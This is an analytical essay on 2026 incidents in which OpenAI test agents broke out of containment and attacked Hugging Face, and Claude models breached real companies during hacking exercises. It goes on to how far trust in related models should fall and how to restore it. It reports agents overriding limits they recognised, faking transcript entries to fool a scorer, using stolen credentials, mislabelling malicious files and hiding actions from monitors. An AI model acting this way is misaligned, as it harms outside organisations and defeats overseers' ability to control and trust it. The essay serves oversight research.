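A few agents did hold back. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering, or manipulating a person to get access. Apparently the same agent had found the first working Hugging Face passwords. So the agents could apply a limit when they gave it enough weight, which makes it harder to argue that they didn't understand limits at all.

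The agents were mistaken about the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. OpenAI wasn't running any such check, so they could have handed in the answers and received full marks. Instead, many attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked. Their mistake gave them a motive for the attack, but they still overrode the limit when they acted on it.

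At least 20 per cent of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small faked entries. METR found that the agents meant this to fool the scorer and rarely reasoned about deceiving people, although some gave harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious files they sent to Hugging Face. The distinction is only mildly reassuring, because an employee who fakes receipts to get past the expenses software is deceiving his employer even if he never thinks about deceiving a person.

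The setup also mattered a great deal. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

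That is strong evidence that impossible tasks set off the misconduct, but not an excuse for it. People get impossible tasks too, and an accountant who can't make a client's books balance is supposed to tell the client.

OpenAI had already tested, by accident, what happens when a developer corrects part of the setup. In early July it discovered that agents had taken control of an internal system, so it rebuilt the system and closed the hole they had used. It restarted the tests on July 7, and by the next day agents had found another way to communicate and had reached the internet. OpenAI had repaired the barrier but left the impossible tasks in place, so this wasn't a fair test, even though the result looks like override.

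In a later, more informative experiment, OpenAI gave models the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its products, and found that this could reduce their tendency to compromise systems outside the task by a factor of more than 100. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that the same model can be much safer in one setup than in another. The July agents had often recognized the limit already, so the new instructions probably made the models give it more weight.

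OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so even a hundredfold drop in the rate of misconduct may still leave a problem. If 10 per cent of agents would misbehave in the old setup (an invented figure) and 0.1 per cent in the new one, a test with 20,000 agents would still produce about 20 that misbehaved.

### A rare accident or a trained habit?

OpenAI calls the incident "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario", meaning a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal. It also stresses that the models lacked the safeguards its customers get. This reading suits OpenAI best, because it implies that the products it sells are much safer than the agents in the test.

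To its credit, OpenAI also published most of the evidence against calling the behavior an outlier. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program found the hidden original and copied it. In another, an agent had to set the time on a social media post but had no proper way to do it, so it took control of the computer to change the time. Training rewarded both actions. OpenAI found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing became more common during training runs that contributed to the main model in the attack. Unauthorized messages between agents didn't become more common overall, but serious ones rose sharply.

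The individual conditions weren't rare, even if their combination was. OpenAI admits that it is difficult to ensure every task can be solved as intended in training runs of this size. Agents had left their first improvised messages in May, when a training task depended on a file they couldn't reach. The most convincing account is that training had rewarded similar conduct, and impossible tasks then led the agents to override limits they recognized. The attack was more of an "outlier" in its size than in the tendency behind it.

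Early reports were milder. Fortune (2026) wrote in late July that the models weren't explicitly hacking Hugging Face and were just trying to complete a task. A Hugging Face employee said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That may be true, but people can act dishonestly without wishing anyone harm, as when an accountant falsifies a tax return to please her client. Hugging Face had presumably seen only what the agents did on its systems, whereas METR could read what the agents wrote beforehand.

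METR has interests too. It took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could redact the report. METR acknowledges that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. But it also wants companies to commission such investigations and, according to The Decoder, has urged them to have the most serious incidents examined for the motives behind them and for how training and deployment produced those motives. The pressure to stay on good terms with OpenAI would favor a gentle account, which makes METR's finding that the agents knew they were out of bounds more credible.

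METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how the behavior arose in training, so the evidence about training comes from OpenAI alone. The investigators also couldn't run the main research model themselves, so they couldn't change its incentives and see what it did.

### Three break-ins by Claude

After OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on July 21, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reviewed its own cybersecurity tests. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, reports that the company checked 141,006 runs in which Claude might have been able to reach the internet. It found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had entered the real systems of three organizations.

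In each incident, Anthropic had set Claude a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking contest in which the player has to retrieve a hidden piece of text. It had told Claude that the environment was simulated and had no internet access, but Claude could reach real systems. Anthropic blamed this on misconfigured environments run by a third party.

The setup explains the start of these incidents much better than it explains the attack on Hugging Face. Claude was supposed to hack something, and it had been given false information about the target. The rest of the assessment depends on what Claude did when that information began to look wrong.

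A locksmith might open a house because his client claimed to own it. So far, he has made an honest mistake. If he then sees another family's photographs in the hall, we learn more about him from what he does next. He could stop, carry on despite realizing that the house belongs to someone else, or tell himself that the photographs must be of the client's cousins. The last case is the hardest to classify because the mistake is sincere but also convenient.

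The three models involved were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that each behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real. *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* (Mexico Business News) reports that all three mistakenly assumed they were still in a simulation. Both accounts can be true if some of the models explained the evidence away.

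The differences don't show which model is most trustworthy, because each was given a different exercise. Anthropic could put all three through the same exercise in a sealed environment, with the same signs that the target was real. But a model that continued despite those signs might have guessed, correctly this time, that it was in a simulation. Telling models that their targets are fictional gives them a reason to dismiss signs that a target is real, which should make them stop.

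An overseer needs to know how often Claude continues when it reaches a real system. The low overall rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, doesn't measure this, because many of the other runs probably never brought Claude near a real system.

Anthropic's explanation also suits Anthropic, since it puts the cause outside the model and partly outside the company. The explanation is probably right about how Claude got access, but it doesn't settle whether each model should have stopped sooner.

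### The model, the developer and the contractor

An overseer of these tests trusted several parties, and each may have failed in a different way. The contractor was supposed to provide an isolated environment and didn't, which was a competence violation unless it knew about the fault. Anthropic relied on the contractor's work and passed a false assurance on to its models. The earliest incident was in April, and Anthropic found all three within about a day of starting its review on July 23, so the evidence seems to have been in its records for months before anyone looked.

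Anthropic said it was "approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were ours alone". Like Ballou's apology in the job-interview experiments, this accepts responsibility, but it doesn't say that the whole failure was Anthropic's. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also lists a temporary halt in training, stronger security and organizational changes. Those actions are better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than the statement. But Claude might still act the same way the next time it reaches a real target, even if the contractor repairs every environment and Anthropic reorganizes every team.

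The same applies if a company's chief executive apologizes to a public inquiry. The apology may show that the company accepts blame, and may commit it to something, but it doesn't come from the model or change it.

OpenAI's own conduct needs to be judged separately. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on them. On June 27 a security alert led staff to agents exchanging messages through an internal system, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5 OpenAI found that agents had taken over that system, and two days later it resumed the tests.

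OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents hadn't grasped that the agents were communicating or why it mattered. This explanation applies the misjudgment reading to a company, and an overseer could test it much as they would for a model, by looking for records of someone recognizing the danger and deciding to continue anyway. METR's report doesn't provide this evidence because METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's handling of the incident.

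OpenAI could have been careless before the breach and honest afterward. In that case, an overseer might believe its report but still not rely on the company to notice the next warning.

### What is a model's own account worth?

A person's confession is evidence partly because she usually has something to lose by confessing. A model's account of why it misbehaved depends on what its developer rewarded in training, so asking the model might be the simplest way to find out but may not be reliable. The model may admit to faults it didn't commit if people gave higher ratings to humble answers, or deny faults it did commit if they rewarded confident reports of success.

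OpenAI says it will train its models to be more honest about their actions and failures. Whether this works will depend on how OpenAI scores the models. If admitting to a shortcut lowers a model's score on the task, training may teach the model to hide shortcuts. A developer could instead score the admission separately and only for accuracy, so that an honest admission doesn't lower the model's score. To judge accuracy, the developer needs some cases in which it already knows what happened, such as tasks where it has planted a chance to cheat.

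In an invented example, a model breaks its limits in 20 of 1,000 runs and must report after each run whether it did. If it reports 16 of the 20 breaches and wrongly reports a breach in 10 of the clean runs, a reported breach has a 62 per cent chance of being real. A denial usefully lowers the chance of a breach from 2 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But if training has led the model to report only 2 of the 20, a denial lowers the chance only to 1.8 per cent. A denial would read the same in both cases, so an overseer could tell them apart only by testing the model on runs where she already knew whether it had broken its limits.

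In the Hugging Face case, the agents' reasoning records revealed more than their outward statements. The agents wrote openly in their chains of thought about deceiving the scorer, while some of their files had false labels. METR also noticed that the agents didn't seem interested in altering the reasoning itself. METR isn't sure why, but suggests it may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. If so, the records are useful partly because nobody has rewarded or punished what models write in them. If a developer penalized every mention of cheating, its model might keep cheating but stop writing about it.

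The records are also too long for people to read, so METR's investigators had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The model's first analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked for a second analysis, which suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because the other agents had approved the change.

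METR saw no specific sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied, but couldn't rule it out. As the analyst, it was also too similar to the model under investigation to provide an independent check. Models from another developer might have different blind spots, and people can check a sample by hand, as METR's investigators tried to do.

A report that a model volunteers would be better evidence than a confession under questioning, for the same reason that security officials give credit to an applicant who corrects a falsehood before they confront her. METR searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting people, and none of them did. Some saw no easy way to do it, so the setup may have been partly at fault as well. Developers could give agents a simple way to report an impossible task, then plant some impossible tasks where cheating would be rewarded and count how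 many agents report them.

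## How far should trust in related models fall after an incident, and what should restore it?

Misconduct by one AI model can be a reason to distrust related models, even though an accountant's false return is no reason to distrust her sister, because developers often build several models from the same starting point and train them on the same tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, two months after OpenAI agents running on other models attacked Hugging Face. Astra took no part in the attack, but it came from the same developer as the models that did, so an overseer had to decide how much of the suspicion should extend to it.

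### What related models share

A model lineage is a group of models that share a base model, training data or training methods. A developer makes a base model by training a network on a huge amount of text. The developer then trains the model further, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results.

Many models can be built from one base model. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report about GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that OpenAI decided not to release because of its behavior in tests. OpenAI hoped to make later GPT-6 models by giving the same base model more reinforcement learning. Those models may have Astra's faults too if the faults came from the base model, but may not if they came from the reinforcement learning.

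So the cause of an incident determines which other models are suspect:

| Where the cause lies | Which other models are suspect |
|---|---|
| The base model | Every model built on it |
| Tasks or scoring used in later training | Models trained on the same tasks, even from a different base |
| Text that a misbehaving model wrote | Models trained on that text |
| Instructions, tools or test environment | Any model in the same setup, related or not |

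*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Cloud and co-workers in which something like the case in the third row happened. Cloud's team told one model, the "teacher," that it loved cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They threw out any answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a second model, the "student," on the rest. The student sometimes developed a preference for cats too. Cloud's team called this subliminal learning.

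Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile, though it would be alarming if misconduct spread this way, because nobody could spot it by reading the numbers. The effect appeared when they used LoRA, a low-compute training method that leaves the original network unchanged and adds a small set of new parameters, but disappeared when they retrained the whole network. It appeared in versions of the Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1.

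The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation. The researchers trained one student model on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. When they later asked the student for its favorite animal, 98 per cent of its answers mentioned wolves under the same prompt, compared with about 1 per cent under a prompt that called it Qwen.

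An overseer can take some reassurance that traits may not spread easily through harmless-looking data, but a test that uses the wrong prompt can miss a trait almost completely. The experiments used small models and studied preferences for certain animals, so they are weak evidence about how a willingness to break rules would spread.

Shared training tasks are probably a more important route. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in training without doing what the developer intended. Two models that train on the same flawed tasks can learn the same trick without either seeing the other's output. Learning it may also affect how they behave on other tasks. Nief and colleagues cite 2025 work by Betley and co-workers on emergent misalignment, in which training models on a narrow task made them misbehave broadly. An overseer who finds that two models learned to cheat on the same coding tasks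 shouldn't assume the problem is limited to coding.

Further training can weaken a tendency without removing it. According to OpenAI figures reported in Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*, GPT-6 Sol tried to get around warnings in 64.4 per cent of cases and its successor did so in 23.5 per cent.

### A sister model under suspicion

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a model has a bad disposition, such as a readiness to override limits it has recognized. The model then breaks out of a test environment. The overseer thinks this would happen with probability 0.5 if the model had the disposition and 0.02 if it didn't, a likelihood ratio of 25. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model has the disposition rises to 57 per cent (0.025 / 0.044).

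The developer also has a sister model. It has the disposition with probability 0.7 if the first model does, and 0.05 if the first model doesn't. The incident raises the probability that the sister model has the disposition from 8 per cent (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.05) to 42 per cent (0.57 × 0.7 + 0.43 × 0.05), although the sister model has done nothing wrong.

The overseer then tests the sister, and it passes. How much the pass should restore trust depends on how many bad models would also have passed. In the table, 98 per cent of good models pass each test, but 60 per cent of bad models pass the easy one and 10 per cent pass the hard one.

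| What the overseer knows | Risk that the first model has the disposition | Risk that the sister has it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% | 8% |
| The first model broke out | 57% | 42% |
| The sister then passed the easy test | 49% | 31% |
| The sister passed the hard test instead | 34% | 7% |

The easy test hardly helps, even if a developer honestly reports a perfect result on it. The sister model's success also lowers the first model's risk, because the two are probably similar. I would be slow to restore the first model's access for that reason, since the 0.7 is only a guess.

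The result depends heavily on that guess. The sister model's risk after the incident would be 14 per cent if it had a 0.2 chance of sharing the first model's disposition, and 56 per cent if that chance were 0.95.

The cause of the incident matters even more. If investigators find that the test environment would have provoked many models without the disposition, the overseer might raise the probability of an incident in such a model from 0.02 to 0.4. After the incident, the first model's risk is then only 6 per cent and the sister's 9 per cent, hardly more than before. Finding the cause can clear a sister model almost as well as the hard test.

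Two OpenAI models took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They may have shared a disposition, or the same impossible tasks may have provoked both. Because both were in the same environment, their joint misconduct doesn't show which explanation is right, but testing each model in other environments could.

### Why an old record can flatter a new model

An overseer may prefer counting violations to guessing at dispositions. In another invented example, an old model committed one violation in 10,000 runs, and its successor has completed 2,000 runs without any. If the overseer starts by treating every possible violation rate as equally likely (a uniform prior), the estimated mean rate is the number of violations plus one, divided by the number of runs plus two.

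The estimate is 0.05 per cent (1 / 2,002) from the successor's runs alone and 0.017 per cent (2 / 12,002) if the overseer pools both records. Pooling makes the successor look three times as safe, even though the added record contains a violation.

The formula would work for a single model that never changed, but here it gives the old model's 9,999 clean runs full weight in judging a successor that may behave differently. Those runs far outweigh the one violation, and many of them may have been easy tasks that gave the old model no reason to misbehave.

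A harsh overseer could count the old violation and ignore the old clean runs, which gives about 0.1 per cent (2 / 2,003). Keeping the records separate is probably better. The overseer can use the old record to decide how suspicious to be and what to test, as with the sister model, and the new one to see how the successor has behaved so far. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* similarly calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future systems.

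Even 2,000 clean runs don't rule out a low rate of misbehaviour. A model that misbehaves on average once in 1,000 runs would get through them without a violation about 14 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, an overseer needs about 3,000 clean runs.

Those runs have to resemble the model's real work and be independent of each other. If 700 agents share a message board, an overseer can't count them as 700 separate trials. For a model that works on one task for days, counting hours may make more sense. By the same calculation, an overseer would then need about 3,000 clean hours to show that violations occur less than once every 1,000 hours.

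### Testing after a repair

Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem with software that shuts down a reactor in an emergency. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a utility that volunteered to show its regulator that such software would fail less than once in 1,000 emergencies. To be 99 per cent confident of this, it needed 4,602 simulated emergencies without a failure. If the software failed once, engineers would have to remove the fault, and someone would then have to decide how long the next test should be.

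One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the same test. This is less strict than it sounds, because it ignores the failure as well as the emergencies the software handled before it. Software that fails on average once in 1,000 emergencies has about a 1 per cent chance of passing the test, so an owner who can retake it as often as he likes will eventually pass without fixing anything.

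Littlewood and Wright first worked out a rule that counts both the failure and the earlier successes. If the failure comes on the 1,000th emergency, the software must handle another 5,635 without failing, which is harder than the original test. If it comes on the 4,602nd, another 2,033 are enough.

They were not satisfied with a rule that can make the second test easier than the first, so they preferred to require a high probability of no failures over a given number of future emergencies. Under this rule, a failure always makes the next test harder. If the regulator wants a 99 per cent chance of no failures in the next 46 emergencies, the first test still takes 4,602, but a failure on the last one means handling another 4,627.

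The first rule would be far too lenient for the successor model in the last example. With one failure, the rule requires 6,635 runs in total, and the old model had already completed 10,000, so an overseer who treated the successor as the same software would not have to test it at all.

Littlewood and Wright gave no credit for the repair itself, because nobody knows how much of the failure rate came from the fault the engineers removed. They also admit that their rules don't account for a repair that makes things worse. That omission matters more for AI. A programmer may be able to correct a few lines of reactor software, but a developer who retrains a model can also change behavior they didn't mean to change, as happens in emergent misalignment.

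The regulator had other advantages too. Everyone agreed that the utility's simulator produced realistic emergencies and that they could tell whether the software had handled each one correctly. The software also couldn't behave better just because it was in a simulator.

After retraining a model, a developer therefore needs to recreate the incident to check whether the repair worked, and to test the model on ordinary work to see what else has changed. Littlewood and Wright note in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence* that assessors in their field often combine test results, experience of similar systems and expert judgment rather informally. AI developers seem to do the same.

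### How OpenAI resumed work

OpenAI had already dealt with one misbehaving model before it disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model, built for very long tasks, that some employees had begun to use. It failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access. OpenAI then built new tests from the failures, retrained the model, began monitoring whole runs and restored limited access. It says that doing better on the new tests led to safer behavior in real use. If so, tests based on incidents can be very useful, though a developer is not the ideal judge of its own repairs.

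After the attack, OpenAI paused some uses of its frontier models and then restored them in stages. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company stopped research runs in which models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, and reviewed each kind of work separately before allowing it to resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. It held back its largest planned run for longer while it gathered evidence from smaller ones, and restarted it on August 28.

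OpenAI also used the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test behind the attack, to see whether models would attack the surrounding security systems if given the chance. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards that customers get, tried to in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did.

That is a striking difference, but a score of zero is stronger evidence after 3,000 tests than after 100, when a true rate of 3 per cent would still be plausible. The tests also covered only one kind of misconduct. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks on software supply chains in simulations. Both results can be right, because a model may have learned not to repeat the last incident and still be more likely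 to cause a different one.

On September 20 a research model got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, but that the run continued for about another two and a half hours. In August OpenAI had said that staff should pause the activity if they couldn't rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert. Either this alert had a lower priority or staff were slow to follow the rule.

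OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, this time for 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the agents found new flaws and ways to reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on October 1.

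These repairs strengthened the models' containment. They may justify training a model within that containment, but they are hardly evidence that the model has become less likely to try to escape. Outsiders also had to take OpenAI's word for some of the repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws the two groups found that affected its production safeguards, but the groups hadn't verified this.

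### One model shelved, another released

GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model involved in the September incident. OpenAI shelved it because it did worse than GPT-6 Astra in tests. It sometimes went ahead without permission or used outside tools when this was unsafe, and it wasn't always honest about what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

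Mint adds that the model had become less "lazy" about hard tasks. This suggests a general difficulty with repairs. A model trained to keep going when a task is hard may also keep going when it should stop and ask.

OpenAI did release GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model with a similar name. It failed a safety test of computer use 4.3 per cent of the time, down from 17.4 per cent for GPT-6 Sol. Digital Trends reports 2.4 per cent for Astra, presumably GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market.

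Judging the two 6.1 models separately was sensible, since Sol had improved on its predecessor and Astra had got worse. But improvement is an odd standard for a release. GPT-6.1 Sol looks good partly because GPT-6 Sol was so bad, and GPT-6.1 Astra could have done worse than GPT-6 Astra and still have behaved better than GPT-6.1 Sol. For a customer deciding what to let a model do, how often it fails matters more than whether it fails less often than the previous version. OpenAI may still have been right to hold Astra to a higher standard, because a more capable model that works with less supervision can do more damage each time it fails.

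OpenAI has since made its decisions more formal. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) as structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular context. thezvi isn't sure OpenAI's version would be enough, but thinks it would be far better than current practice if the company fully carried it out.

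Safety cases could make it easier to work out what an incident means for other models, because they list what each claim of safety depends on. If a safety case relies on a model being unable to reach the internet, and a different model then reaches it from the same system, the argument fails for both, whether or not the models are related. If the argument depends instead on how the developer trained the model, an incident casts doubt on every model trained in the same way.

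### Restoring permissions by task

The calculations and OpenAI's experience suggest a procedure in four steps:

1. *Restrict.* The overseer suspends the permissions that made the incident possible, for the model that misbehaved and for any other model that may share the cause. At this stage the cause is unknown, so the list should be generous, but it doesn't have to include every permission.
2. *Find the cause.* Investigators read the records and rerun the incident with parts of the setup changed. If a faulty environment explains it, the overseer can clear most relatives quickly and check other models that use the same environment.
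3. *Test the relatives.* Each suspect model faces the conditions that led to the incident, as well as ordinary work, under the prompts and tools that it will really have. The developer should keep some of the tests out of training, because a model that has practised on a test may pass it without having changed much elsewhere.
4. *Restore permissions by task.* The overseer begins with work in which a violation would do little harm, and sets a stricter standard for each more dangerous permission. Another violation makes the next test longer.

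Whether to keep using a sister model depends on whether its work is worth more than the expected loss from misconduct. In an invented example, a model with the bad disposition misuses its access once in 100 runs, and each misuse costs $1,000. If there is a 42 per cent chance that the sister model has this disposition, the expected loss is $4.20 a run. Using it to edit drafts is worth $5 a run, so it can continue editing.

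Letting the same sister model manage a customer database is worth $50 a run, but misconduct there would cost $1 million. With a 42 per cent risk that the model is bad, the expected loss is $4,200 a run, and it is still about $700 after the model passes the hard test. The model shouldn't get this job back until that risk is below 0.5 per cent. Two more tests as good as the hard one could bring it that low, but only if a bad model that passes one of them is no more likely than any other bad model to pass the next.

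A monitor that stops 95 per cent of attempted misuse would cut the expected loss after the hard test to about $35, so the sister model could return to its old job under the monitor. The monitor would have to stay, because, as with the accountant's reviewer, good behavior under a monitor isn't strong evidence of how the model would behave without one.

### Overreaction, cost and tests that models recognize

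Restrictions on related models may fall mostly on models that are fine. In the example, the sister model still had a 58 per cent chance of not having the disposition. Incidents are also common enough that the restrictions could become a constant burden. By October 2026, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. If every report shut down a whole lineage, developers would have good reason to look less hard for incidents.

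Restricting a few of the related models' permissions for a limited time is better than ignoring those models. The overseer can say in advance what evidence would lift the restriction, and can be more lenient with a developer that reports an incident before anyone else finds it. A developer would be right to complain if it had to wait months for a verdict on a model with a 9 per cent risk.

The extra computing and delays that safeguards bring are harder to dismiss. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models, and says its new requirements have delayed its research and releases. In a proposal reported on December 1, OpenAI said it had paused despite the competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories applied similar standards. Anthropic delayed the early training of new models by six weeks, but said it had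 decided to do so independently of any safety incident.

OpenAI proposed common standards that would require each company to show it had adequate safeguards before its models passed an agreed level of capability. This would reduce the disadvantage of being careful, if companies could agree on how to measure capability. OpenAI favors perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. According to TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published. A rule based on these scores would let each developer decide when the rule applies.

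The most serious objection is that a model may recognize a test and behave well only until it is over. In the example, a bad model that recognizes the hard test 80 per cent of the time, and always passes when it does, would pass 82 per cent of the time overall. A clean result would then lower the sister model's risk only from 42 to 38 per cent, a smaller drop than the easy test produced. Running the test thousands of times wouldn't help if the model recognized it each time for the same reason.

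Reading a model's reasoning may reveal that it has recognized a test, but OpenAI expects this to become less reliable as models become more capable and harder to monitor. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also says that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's chain of thought.

Overseers can make tests harder for a model to recognize by building them from records of real work, or by planting occasional chances to cheat in real tasks where a violation would do no damage. They can also watch the model as they restore each permission, since it is then doing real work. This is another reason to begin with tasks where misjudging the model would do little harm.
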